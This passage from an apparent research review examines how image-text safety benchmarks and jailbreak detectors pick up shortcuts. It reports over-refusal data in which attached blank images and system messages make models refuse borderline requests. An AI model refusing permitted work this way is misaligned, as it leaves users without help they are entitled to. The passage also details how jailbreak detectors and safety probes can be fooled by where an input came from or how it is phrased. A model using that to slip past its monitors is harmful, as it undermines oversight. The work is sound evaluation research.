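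A system message that described the image as a placeholder and told the model to disregard it helped only a little, reducing the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 54 to 42 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the canvas had not affected, the message itself caused refusals. With no image attached, this model refused 14% of the borderline requests without a system message, 24% with a message that only told it to respond to the text, and 40% when the message also said that any attached file was a placeholder.

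Zhang and colleagues call the effect of attaching an image a shortcut. Their experiments show that some models' refusals depend on the image and that removing it changes the result. They did not examine any training data, so they have no direct evidence that an attached image predicted harm in any dataset.

### Harmful answers with and without the canvas

More refusals can also mean fewer harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful requests from OR-Bench, built in the same way as the borderline ones.

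| Hosted model | Harmful answers without an image | Harmful answers with a blank canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 13% |

The reduction in harmful answers is clear for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but for GPT-4o mini it is too small to be statistically significant with 100 requests. In all three affected models, refusals of borderline requests rose more than harmful answers fell. Which change matters more depends on how common each kind of request is and how much worse a harmful answer is than an unnecessary refusal.

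Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2% of the OR-Bench requests, which left little room for the canvas to lower the rate. The researchers therefore also tested requests that more often draw harmful answers from this model. The canvas reduced harmful answers from 17% to 7% on plainly worded requests from HarmBench, another safety benchmark. On requests disguised as computer code, harmful answers rose from 63% to 73% with the canvas, but the increase was just short of statistical significance.

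The canvas had the opposite effect on two open models, raising harmful answers from 48% to 81% for Pixtral 12B and from 37% to 76% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A dataset that attached images only to harmful requests would therefore make these two models look less safe than they are with text alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look safer.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, could have introduced some error. In a comparison with human labels on an earlier set of responses, it overcounted refusals by 3.8 points more when an image was attached (95% interval −8.3 to 15.9). An error at the top of that interval could explain much of an increase of about 23 points, but not the largest increases.

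### Coloured markers in SAVeS

Unlike a blank canvas, a red circle around an object can suggest danger. In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) tested how such markers affect safety judgements, using scenes in which a robot receives an instruction that may or may not be safe. For example, putting the items from a counter into a glass jar is fine if they are sweets, but dangerous if they are detergent pods and the jar is labelled for children. The markers highlight objects without changing the hazard.

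The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 67 pairs of safe and unsafe scenes from the robot part of MSSBench, which is separate from MSSBench chat. A response counts as cautious if the model refused or warned of a risk, even the wrong one.

| Circles in the image | Cautious, unsafe scenes | Correct hazard named, unsafe scenes | Cautious, safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
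| White | 41.8% | 19.4% | 14.9% |
| Green | 49.3% | 14.9% | 29.9% |
| Red | 73.1% | 28.4% | 38.8% |

Red circles helped the model find some hazards, but they also made it cautious in many more safe scenes. In most of the unsafe scenes where it was cautious, it did not name the correct hazard.

The prompt's wording contributed to this result. The 73.1% came from prompting the model to focus on red circles. With a prompt that mentioned circles but no colour, the same red circles produced caution in only 46.3% of the unsafe scenes. The table therefore measures the combined effect of markers and instructions, not colour alone.

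Hinojosa and colleagues also built a dataset of 60 scenarios, each with one instruction and two AI-generated images, one safe and one unsafe. Since both images are generated, a detector of generated images could not separate the classes. When the researchers added circles, a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters was cautious in 91.7% of the unsafe scenes, up from 56.7%, but also in 95.0% of the safe scenes, up from 60.0%. The model had become more cautious in both kinds of scene, which a test with only unsafe scenes would have recorded as a large gain in safety.

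Unlike the blank canvas, a red marker like these circles often does indicate danger. The picture also determines whether the instruction is safe in these scenes, so a model has good reason to pay attention to the marker. Such markers could still become a shortcut if annotators left circles or arrows only on the hazardous pictures. Removing the markers, or adding similar ones to the harmless pictures, would prevent this.

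### Harmless controls in the same visual form

A dataset that includes harmful documents and diagrams also needs harmless ones as controls. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI-generated images that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. If the harmless images were all photographs, a detector could get a perfect score by flagging every document and diagram. To prevent this, the benchmark's detector test includes 200 harmless controls in the same visual forms as the harmful images. The 500 harmful images are a random sample of those that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful.

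All the detectors in the table received only the image. The last four rows show general-purpose models that Zhu and colleagues instructed to act as detectors. With the general policy, the model judged the image in one step, while with separate conditions it checked for relevant content, real harm, visual evidence of that harm, and context that made the image harmless.

| Detector | Harmful images caught | False positives |
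|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, general policy | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, separate conditions | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, separate conditions | 90.8% | 0.0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful images and harmless controls at almost the same rate, so its few detections are no evidence that it recognised this kind of harm. GPT-5.4 with separate conditions caught 90.8% of the harmful images and flagged none of the controls, so it can't have been reacting merely to the presence of a document or diagram. Zero false positives among 200 controls is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5% on similar images.

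A low false-positive rate is weaker evidence of accuracy when a detector rarely flags anything. LlavaGuard flagged only 8 of the 500 harmful images, so it would probably have flagged few of the controls even if it flagged images at random.

Images with the same visual form, such as two invoices, can still differ in canvas size, font, amount of text or image generator. If these differences correlated with the label, a detector could use them and still pass nearly all the harmless invoices. Testing for this would require pairs of harmful and harmless documents with the same layout and generator and about the same amount of text.

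## Attack detectors trained on benign and harmful images from different sources

A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's refusal training. Many detectors look for jailbreaks in embeddings, an encoder's numerical summaries of its inputs, or in the activations of the model they protect. Developers usually take harmless examples from general question-answering or captioning datasets and harmful ones from attack benchmarks. The pictures in those benchmarks often come from a script or an image generator, so their origin could give away the label. No study discussed here has tested whether an image-text detector uses this cue, but several ran controls that limit how much of a detector's performance it could explain.

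### Where the images came from

The confound is clearest in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examines how vision-language models represent harmful inputs. It compares 3,000 harmless items from LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about COCO photographs, with 7,290 harmful items from the attack benchmarks HADES and MM-SafetyBench. Each of the 750 harmful requests in HADES and 1,680 in MM-SafetyBench comes with three images: a generated image, a rendering of harmful keywords, and a combination of both. Labeling photographs as harmless and all other images as harmful would therefore classify all 10,290 items correctly.

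*VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on CLIP embeddings. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the protected model's activations to measure whether an input was closer to known harmless or known harmful examples. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) developed manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK), which tracks how an input's nearest harmless neighbours change from layer to layer. The paper developed MTK mainly for text and also applied it to vision-language models.

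| Study | Harmless, training | Harmful, training | Harmless, test | Harmful, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, analysis | LLaVA-Instruct | HADES, MM-SafetyBench | Same source | Same sources |
| Wei and colleagues, defence | None | 100 HADES items | MM-Vet, ScienceQA, MME | Other HADES items, MM-SafetyBench, RedTeam2K |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT4V-Caption, CC3M | JailbreakV-28K | Same sources, MM-Vet, MMBench | Same source and five other attack sets |
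| Hua and colleagues, simple test | 414 MM-Vet-v2 items | None | Rest of MM-Vet-v2 | MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, JailbreakV-28K |
| Hua and colleagues, mixed test | Several text and image-text sets | Includes two JailbreakV-28K attack families | Several sets, including VizWiz | Includes a third JailbreakV-28K family |
| MTK, text experiments | Dolly | AdvBench requests, no jailbreaks | Dolly, OR-Bench | Jailbreaks based on AdvBench |

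### What a general-purpose encoder could detect

In the simple test, every harmless item came from MM-Vet-v2, a benchmark of general image understanding, so a detector could succeed by recognising that dataset. Hua and colleagues fitted a detector to only the harmless training items and scored each new input by its distance from them. The detector's AUROC was 0.994 with activations from a LLaVA model and still 0.977 with embeddings from FLAVA, a general-purpose encoder for images and text.

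The FLAVA result is a useful baseline because it shows that the test doesn't require access to the protected model's own safety training. FLAVA could have relied on the subject matter, the wording or the look of the images, and the test does not show which.

On the mixed test, the best FLAVA classifier had an AUROC of 0.617, while Hua and colleagues' two methods reached 0.977 and 0.986 on LLaVA. They conclude that detectors need access to the internals of the model they protect. The low FLAVA score is good evidence that whatever made the simple test easy was not enough for the mixed test. But FLAVA's drop from 0.977 on the simple test to 0.617 on the mixed one doesn't isolate the effect of changing the data, because the two tests used different kinds of FLAVA classifier.

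The baseline also can't rule out a source cue in the stronger methods. Before scoring an input, they pass its activations through a small network trained to do two things: separate harmless from harmful examples, and group together examples from the same dataset. One of the methods then computes

s(x) = min D(x, harmless dataset) − min D(x, harmful dataset),

where D is the distance from input x to a training dataset, adjusted for how spread out that dataset is, and each minimum is over all datasets of that kind. A high score means that x is closer to a known harmful dataset than to any known harmless one. The method therefore uses dataset identity by design. Dropping the grouping objective markedly reduced performance, but this doesn't show which properties of a dataset the network uses to group its items.

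HiddenDetect, a 2025 method, measures how closely a model's activations match a direction associated with refusal, according to Zhang and colleagues' MTK paper. A picture's origin can affect the score only by moving the activations along that direction. In Hua and colleagues' tests with LLaVA models, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.805 on the simple test and 0.901 on the mixed one, so it did not drop as FLAVA did. However, the attacks also differed between the tests, and irrelevant pictures can make some models refuse, so visual cues can still affect a score based on refusal.

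### New harmless datasets

The JailDAM detector learns only from harmless examples and flags whatever looks unfamiliar. Hua and colleagues added harmless datasets that JailDAM had not been trained on, including VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical images.

| JailDAM | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| With new harmless datasets | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

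The detector still caught nearly all the attacks, but false alarms rose from about 5 to about 76 for every 100 attacks it caught. This is direct evidence that an image-text detector can mistake a new source for an attack. It doesn't show whether the detector reacted to image size, rendering, subject matter or the questions, because a medical scan differs from an everyday photograph in all of these ways.

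MTK also trains its final detector only on harmless examples, but it performed better on data from a new source. On Llama 2 7B, at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged only 2% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous. Alarming vocabulary alone therefore can't explain its detections. These were text prompts, so the result doesn't show whether an image's source would affect the detector.

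### Held-out attack sets

Qi and colleagues trained the attack detector VLMShield on 80% of a dataset with 22,000 harmless and 22,400 harmful items. All the harmful items came from JailbreakV-28K. On the remaining 20%, VLMShield made no false alarms and missed at most 0.19% of the attacks. A detector could have scored perfectly on that 20% just by recognising the source, so the tests on other datasets are more informative.

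| New dataset | Label | VLMShield errors |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Harmful | 0.00% |
| AdvBench-M | Harmful | 0.41% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful | 0.71% |
| VLSafe | Harmful | 1.62% |
| HADES | Harmful | 2.13% |
| MMBench | Harmless | 0.16% |
| MM-Vet | Harmless | 3.67% |

VLMShield can't be flagging everything from outside its two harmless training sources, because it classified nearly all of MMBench and MM-Vet as harmless. It also can't depend on features found only in JailbreakV-28K, because it detected attacks from five other datasets.

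A cue common to many attack sets could still help a detector. For example, FigStep uses pictures of text, and HADES and MM-SafetyBench use generated images and rendered keywords. AdvBench-M partly tests this because its pictures come from the internet. VLMShield missed only 0.41% of AdvBench-M attacks, so it can flag an input without a generated or rendered picture. But AdvBench-M also contains jailbreak text, which alone may have been enough for VLMShield to flag the attacks.

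Hua and colleagues' test on a held-out attack family has a similar limit. Their methods can detect a kind of attack they were not trained on, but all three attack families come from one benchmark, which may have prepared their images in similar ways. On a separate set of multi-turn attacks, both methods failed without any examples from that set but improved greatly after training on 5 to 10 of them. The methods could have learned to recognize the attack, the dataset or both from those examples.

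### Do clustered embeddings rule out artefacts?

Qi and colleagues argue that VLMShield's features reflect the meaning of an attack rather than dataset artefacts such as image resolution or text length. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. Attack sets of the same type clustered together and apart from the harmless data. They reason that if artefacts were responsible, each dataset would form its own cluster.

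This holds only for artefacts that differ between the attack sets. Sets with similar rendered text or image generators would cluster together because of those shared traits. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot also don't reliably reflect distances in the original data.

Their numerical comparison is also inconclusive. It used maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The distance from harmless items was 0.866 for image-based jailbreaks and 0.906 for text-based ones. The two kinds of jailbreak were even further from each other, at 1.000, so the embeddings evidently represent much besides harmfulness.

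The harmful and harmless items overlapped in another set of plots that used only the images. This is weak evidence against an image cue, because a trained classifier can find differences that a plot or unsupervised clustering misses, such as the traces of enlargement in DINOv2 outputs. A classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings alone would have been a better check.

### Comparisons within the harmful set

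Wei and colleagues trained probes to sort inputs into three groups: harmless, harmful and refused, and harmful but answered. They found nearly perfect scores in the middle and later layers and concluded that the models recognise harmful requests even when answering them. The probes' success at separating harmless from harmful inputs is weak evidence for this, because those inputs also come from different sources. The comparison between refused and answered requests is better controlled, since both groups contain the same kinds of harmful items.

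Their defence relies on this second comparison. It averages the activations for 50 answered and 50 refused HADES items separately, and uses the difference between the two averages as a "jailbreak direction". It then measures how far adding the picture to the request moves the model's activations along that direction. If the movement is large enough, the defence removes it.

When only HADES items are used, the direction cannot come from the difference between LLaVA-Instruct and the attack benchmarks, but the type of picture could still contribute to it. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 84.9% of HADES requests with combined pictures, 77.3% with generated ones and 73.7% with rendered keywords, so combined pictures made up about 36% of the answered items but only 24% of the refused ones.

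Wei and colleagues largely ruled this out by calculating the direction separately for each type of picture in HADES, MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K. At the layer they examined, every pair of the nine directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical. They also compared five generated pictures for each HADES request, and those that matched the request more closely moved the activations further along the direction. The requests and the type of picture were the same throughout, so neither can explain this.

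Pushing activations along this direction also made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer 67.7% to 80.1% of the harmful requests it had refused. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but it does not show that the model, or a probe on its activations, can tell harmful from harmless pictures without using their source.

### Harmless images that contain text

Because many attack pictures contain words, a detector might learn to flag any picture containing text. Wei et al. and Qi et al. both tested harmless items from MM-Vet, a benchmark of 218 questions, some of which require reading text in an image.

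Wei and colleagues' defence lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score only from 32.1 to 31.6, so it doesn't severely disrupt answers about ordinary images, including some with text. However, an average score can't show how often the defence intervened, or whether it did so mostly on images with text.

VLMShield's error rate of 3.67% on MM-Vet corresponds to 8 false alarms, too few for a detector that flags every picture with text. But Qi and colleagues don't report which questions these were, and if all eight involved reading, the false-alarm rate on such images would be higher than 3.67%. Harmless words rendered with the same font, layout and canvas as the attack pictures would be a stricter control, since MM-Vet wasn't built to resemble those pictures.

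### Controlled tests on text-only probes

The closest direct evidence that safety probes learn superficial cues comes from text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy exceeded 98% when training and test requests came from the same datasets. They report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, though their detailed results include drops as small as 4.2 points on harmless requests from Dolly.

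The failures were mostly missed attacks. Accuracy was 79.2% to 95.2% on Dolly's benign requests, but only 0.0% to 30.5% on HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% on AdvBench, both of which contain only harmful requests. The paper reports accuracy but not AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly placed threshold could also have produced this pattern.

Word counts also predicted the labels. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines the frequencies of words or short phrases in each class, was 84% to 100% accurate on data from familiar sources. The datasets therefore contain a wording cue, but this result does not show that the probes use it.

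To test that, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests. The table shows accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, as the harmless class. In the last two columns, the correct answer is always "harmless".

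| Model and harmful dataset | Original data | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

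The probes flagged most of the harmless requests that kept the phrasing of harmful ones, but far fewer when those requests were paraphrased. This is strong evidence that the probes used instruction patterns. Testing paraphrased harmful requests as well would show whether the probes miss real harm when the phrasing changes.

The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary, such as one about how to kill a Python process. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify requests, accuracy was at least 96.5% on every dataset tested, so the models could recognise harm even though the probes had learned to detect something else.

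### Leaving out whole datasets

Random splits hide such failures because they put every dataset in both the training and the test data. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains a classifier on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to probes for malicious text prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones.

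On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Datasets with only one label don't fully explain the gap, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with both labels. New datasets can also contain unfamiliar attacks, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap.

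A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. To find the features whose value depends on particular datasets, Fomin calculated

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. If a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.2 without one of the datasets, r is at most 0.25. A negative value means that the feature has switched from indicating one label to indicating the other. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the top features were shortcuts.

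The datasets are recognisable, and some of the classifier's weights depend on them, but this doesn't prove that the features identifying each dataset cause the classifier's poor performance on new ones. Standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and projecting out directions that identify the dataset, did not close the performance gap. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), the earlier study also found that these features do not causally account for the gap.

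### Asking the model to classify before reading the probe

David and Fomin tested a different remedy. They added a short instruction after the user's request and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. The table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, averaged over nine datasets not used to train the probe.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
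| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The malicious-or-benign instruction improved results for 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. An instruction with meaningless labels worked about as well on Llama and Gemma, so the gain there comes mostly from asking for a classification rather than from mentioning harm. Qwen's probe was already close to the maximum and gained little.

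These gains are small compared with the gaps Fomin measured, though the two studies used different datasets. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe recognises harm itself or that the instruction removes shortcuts. The approach may still be worth testing on images, since probes that read activations after a written safety policy transferred better between MSSBench chat and VSCBench.

### The missing experiment with images

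An image version of Wang and colleagues' tests would keep each request fixed and change only the source of its picture. Researchers could take explicitly harmful requests from HADES and harmless requests that suit any picture, such as "Describe this image", and pair each one once with a COCO photograph and once with a generated or rendered picture. For the harmless requests, the generated or rendered pictures would need to have harmless content but come from the same generator or script as the attack pictures.

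| Request | Photograph | Generated or rendered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | As in training | New combination |
| Harmful | New combination | As in training |

The detector would first train on the usual data, in which photographs appear only in the harmless class. Its threshold would be set to flag 5% of harmless requests with photographs. If the detector relied on the picture's source, false alarms would rise for harmless requests with generated or rendered pictures, and it would miss more harmful requests with photographs. With 500 items in each group, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%, so an increase to 15% would be easy to detect.

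The researchers would then retrain the detector with both kinds of picture in both classes, keeping the requests and the amount of training data the same, and repeat the test on new images. If the error rates for the two kinds became similar, the original pairing of source and label would be the likely cause of the earlier difference.

A detector might pass this test by ignoring the picture and using only the request. The experiment therefore also needs cases in which the picture makes a harmless request harmful. MM-SafetyBench already includes such cases. For these, the photograph would have to convey the same harmful content as the picture it replaces.

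## Matched pairs and crossed designs that remove the cue

Dataset builders can stop a cue from predicting the label by putting it in both classes. A matched pair consists of a harmful and a harmless example that differ, as far as possible, only in what decides the label. A crossed design combines every scene with every request, so that neither the scene nor the request alone decides the label. The table compares four datasets that use these designs.

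| Dataset | What harmful and harmless examples share | What can still reveal the label |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Image library and text tool, sometimes also the picture or caption | The style of the caption |
| SafetyPairs | Most of the scene | Traces of image editing |
| Same-image pairs | The whole photograph | The wording of the request |
| Four-way control | The hazardous scene or the action request | A cue in the scene added to a cue in the request |

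### Rebuilt memes and benign confounders

Hateful Memes is a Facebook AI dataset of 10,000 captioned pictures, many of which are hateful only when the picture and caption are taken together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the caption "love the way you smell today", which is harmless over a picture of roses but mean over a picture of a skunk.

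Memes on social media come from many image sources and editing tools, which could create a source confound. To reduce this risk and to have a clear licence for the pictures, Kiela and colleagues rebuilt every meme. They began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and filtered them to about 46,000 candidates. They left out memes with slurs, because the text alone would show that those memes were hateful. For each candidate, annotators searched Getty Images for a stock picture that preserved the meme's meaning, and discarded the meme if they found none. They then placed the original caption over the new picture with a tool made for the project, and other annotators rated the result.

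When the raters judged a meme hateful, annotators looked for a small change that would make it harmless. They could replace the picture (swapping a skunk for roses) or the caption (using "skunks have a very particular smell" instead). Kiela and colleagues call these harmless versions benign confounders. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, and 10% are hateful because of one part alone, almost always the caption. The harmless half consists of memes with a replaced picture (20%), memes with a replaced caption (20%) and unrelated harmless memes (10%).

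| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only, whole-image features | 52.7% | 0.537 |
| Picture only, object regions | 52.4% | 0.577 |
| Caption only (BERT) | 62.8% | 0.690 |
| Average of separate picture and caption scores | 63.2% | 0.693 |
| Best combined model (Visual BERT COCO) | 69.5% | 0.754 |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% | – |

The picture-only classifiers did little better than chance, so the rebuilt pictures seem to contain no strong cue that these networks could learn. Captions alone beat chance by 0.190, and the best combined model beat captions alone by a further 0.064.

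The confounders limit what a caption-only rule can achieve, but they don't force it down to 0.5. Out of 100 test memes, 50 are hateful, and 20 of the harmless ones have a hateful meme's caption over a new picture. Suppose each of those 20 captions appears once with each label. The other 30 hateful memes and 30 harmless ones then have captions of their own, and a perfect caption-only rule would rank all of these correctly. Its AUROC would be

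0.6 + 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.92.

The first 0.6 is the share of hateful memes with unique captions, which outrank every harmless meme. The remaining 0.4 outrank the harmless memes with unique captions and tie with the rest. The same ceiling applies to pictures, because the dataset has as many replaced captions as replaced pictures. The design therefore allows equally strong cues in captions and pictures, but the classifiers evidently gained more from the captions.

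One reason may be that the hateful captions come from real memes, while annotators wrote the replacements. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that annotators made most hateful memes harmless by replacing the caption with one that simply described the picture. A plain, descriptive style could then indicate a harmless meme whatever the picture shows.

According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the organisers of a competition based on the dataset later included 140 new benign confounders in the second development set, chosen because the VisualBERT model misclassified them. Choosing examples this way makes a test especially hard for that model, whether or not its mistakes came from a shortcut.

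Competitors soon matched the human annotators' accuracy. VentureBeat's *AI still struggles to recognize hateful memes, but it's slowly improving* gives accuracies of 83.4%, 85.6% and 85.8% for the top three entries on the public leaderboard. With the proportions above, a rule that used only captions or only pictures could be right at most 80% of the time (60 memes out of 100, plus half of the other 40). If the leaderboard's test set had similar proportions, the top entries must have combined captions and pictures.

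### Performance on other meme datasets

Rebuilding the memes made Hateful Memes more uniform, but also less like the memes people post. *HateSieve* (2024) tested whether models fine-tuned on one meme dataset work on others, using Hateful Memes, Harm-C (about COVID-19) and Harm-P (about US politics). Models trained on Harm-C or Harm-P did well on their own dataset and worse on Hateful Memes, but they transferred better between Harm-C and Harm-P than to Hateful Memes.

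*HateSieve* attributes this to subject matter, since Hateful Memes covers racist, sexist, homophobic and religious hate. The way the memes were made could also contribute. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) describes Hateful Memes as synthesised, while *SAFE-MEME* (2024) calls the Harm-P memes realistic. Testing models on both the original memes and their rebuilt versions would separate the two explanations, because the subject would stay the same.

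A method that looks up examples instead of learning from them seems to depend less on the dataset. *SyRHM* (2026) classifies each meme using similar memes from a database. Its accuracy on Harm-C was 70.3% with examples from Harm-C's training data, 68.9% with examples from Hateful Memes, and 75.1% with examples from MultiOFF, a collection of offensive memes from social media. Only the database changed in this test, so the results are weak evidence of how a trained classifier would transfer.

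### Editing one detail of an image

A replacement picture can differ from the original in many ways besides its meaning, but image-editing software makes closer matches possible. In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) took unsafe images from LlavaGuard, a dataset that comes with written safety policies, and removed only the part that made each image unsafe. This produced 1,510 pairs, or 3,020 images.

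The process has four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, receives the policy, a caption of the image and an explanation of why it is unsafe. It writes a short instruction for the edit, such as removing a weapon.
2. The editing model Flux Kontext carries out the instruction four times with different random seeds.
3. GPT-4o answers about five yes-or-no questions about each edited image. Some check that the unsafe detail has changed, and others check that the rest has not.
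4. The researchers inspect the images that pass.

If no edit passes the questions, the process writes a new instruction, up to three times in all. About 72% of the edits failed the questions, and the researchers rejected 23% of those that passed. In one failed edit, the software needlessly changed the look of a flag.

Helbling and colleagues edited only the unsafe images, because turning unsafe images into safe ones gave more realistic results than the reverse. Every safe image is therefore the output of an editing model, and every unsafe image is an original. A classifier could label all 3,020 images correctly just by detecting which ones had been edited. The editing model, Flux Kontext, rebuilds the whole picture from a compressed representation, so it could leave traces even in areas that look unchanged.

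This would matter most for a classifier that both trains and tests on the pairs. Its builders could remove the cue by also editing each unsafe image in a way that doesn't affect safety, such as changing the colour of a wall, so that both images pass through the same software.

The main tests of the dataset used vision-language models without further training, so the models had no opportunity to learn that edited images are safe. Accuracy was 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points lower on SafetyPairs than on a balanced sample of LlavaGuard, and Helbling and colleagues conclude that their pairs are harder. A breakdown by class suggests a different explanation. The share of safe images that a model wrongly flags can be calculated from the published figures, because it equals recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy when the classes are equal in size.

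| Model | Unsafe images caught, LlavaGuard → SafetyPairs | Safe images flagged, LlavaGuard → SafetyPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 67.4% → 61.7% | 21.6% → 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 44.5% → 37.0% | 10.7% → 10.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 46.8% → 37.1% | 11.0% → 8.5% |
| InternVL3 14B | 31.6% → 20.9% | 6.6% → 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.9% → 64.2% | 19.3% → 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.3% → 47.0% | 13.5% → 13.0% |
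| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.2% → 43.6% | 16.6% → 9.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% → 39.2% | 10.0% → 13.0% |

Only GPT-4o flagged noticeably more of the edited safe images than of LlavaGuard's ordinary ones. For the other models, all or nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from the unedited unsafe images. This may be because the selection process kept only images that a small edit could make safe, and the danger in those may be easier to overlook.

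Helbling and colleagues also trained linear probes on the outputs of CLIP and three other image encoders, using between 2 and 32 images per class. Adding the edited safe images to the training data improved the probes' results on held-out LlavaGuard images. These test images were unedited, so traces of editing can't explain the improvement. Some of the gain may come from having more training images.

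### One photograph with two requests

Using the same photograph in both classes removes every image cue. In their study of safety probes, Zhang and colleagues did this with the 198 MOSSBench photographs that each have one harmless and one harmful request, for a total of 396 records.

They trained three versions of a probe on activations from the end of the prompt. For the first, the prompt contained the photograph and a fixed placeholder instead of the request. For the second, it contained the real request and a plain grey canvas the size of the photograph. For the third, it contained both the photograph and the request. Both requests in a pair had the same grey canvas, so the canvas could not reveal the label. The table shows AUROCs at the second of the four layers they tested.

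| Input to the model | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and placeholder | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Grey canvas and request | 0.9645 | 0.9360 |
| Photograph and request | 0.9390 | 0.9066 |

The image-only result has to be 0.5 because both records in a pair give the probe identical activations. But the probe with a grey canvas did slightly better than the one with the photograph, so these pairs can't show whether a model uses the scene.

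Alarming vocabulary was not the main reason for the probes' high scores. In 133 of the pairs, neither request contained any of 80 listed hazard words, and the grey-canvas probes still reached 0.9760 and 0.9731. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probes separate the classes by sentence structure and by what the requests refer to. Since the request is supposed to decide the label here, the probes may also have detected the user's intent. Replacing the harmful content while keeping the grammar, as Wang and colleagues did with text prompts, would help distinguish these explanations.

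Splitting the data by the wording of the request inflated the results on MSSBench chat, but it lowers them here because the same photograph can appear in training with one label and in testing with the other. With this split, probes on Qwen3-VL-8B that had memorised photographs scored between 0.11 and 0.29, far worse than guessing.

### Requests that state the image's danger

In many safety benchmarks, the request describes the danger that the picture shows, which makes the picture unnecessary. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. They define it with a safety judge J that labels an input safe or unsafe. For an unsafe pair of a request T and an image I, leakage means that

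J(T, I) = J(T),

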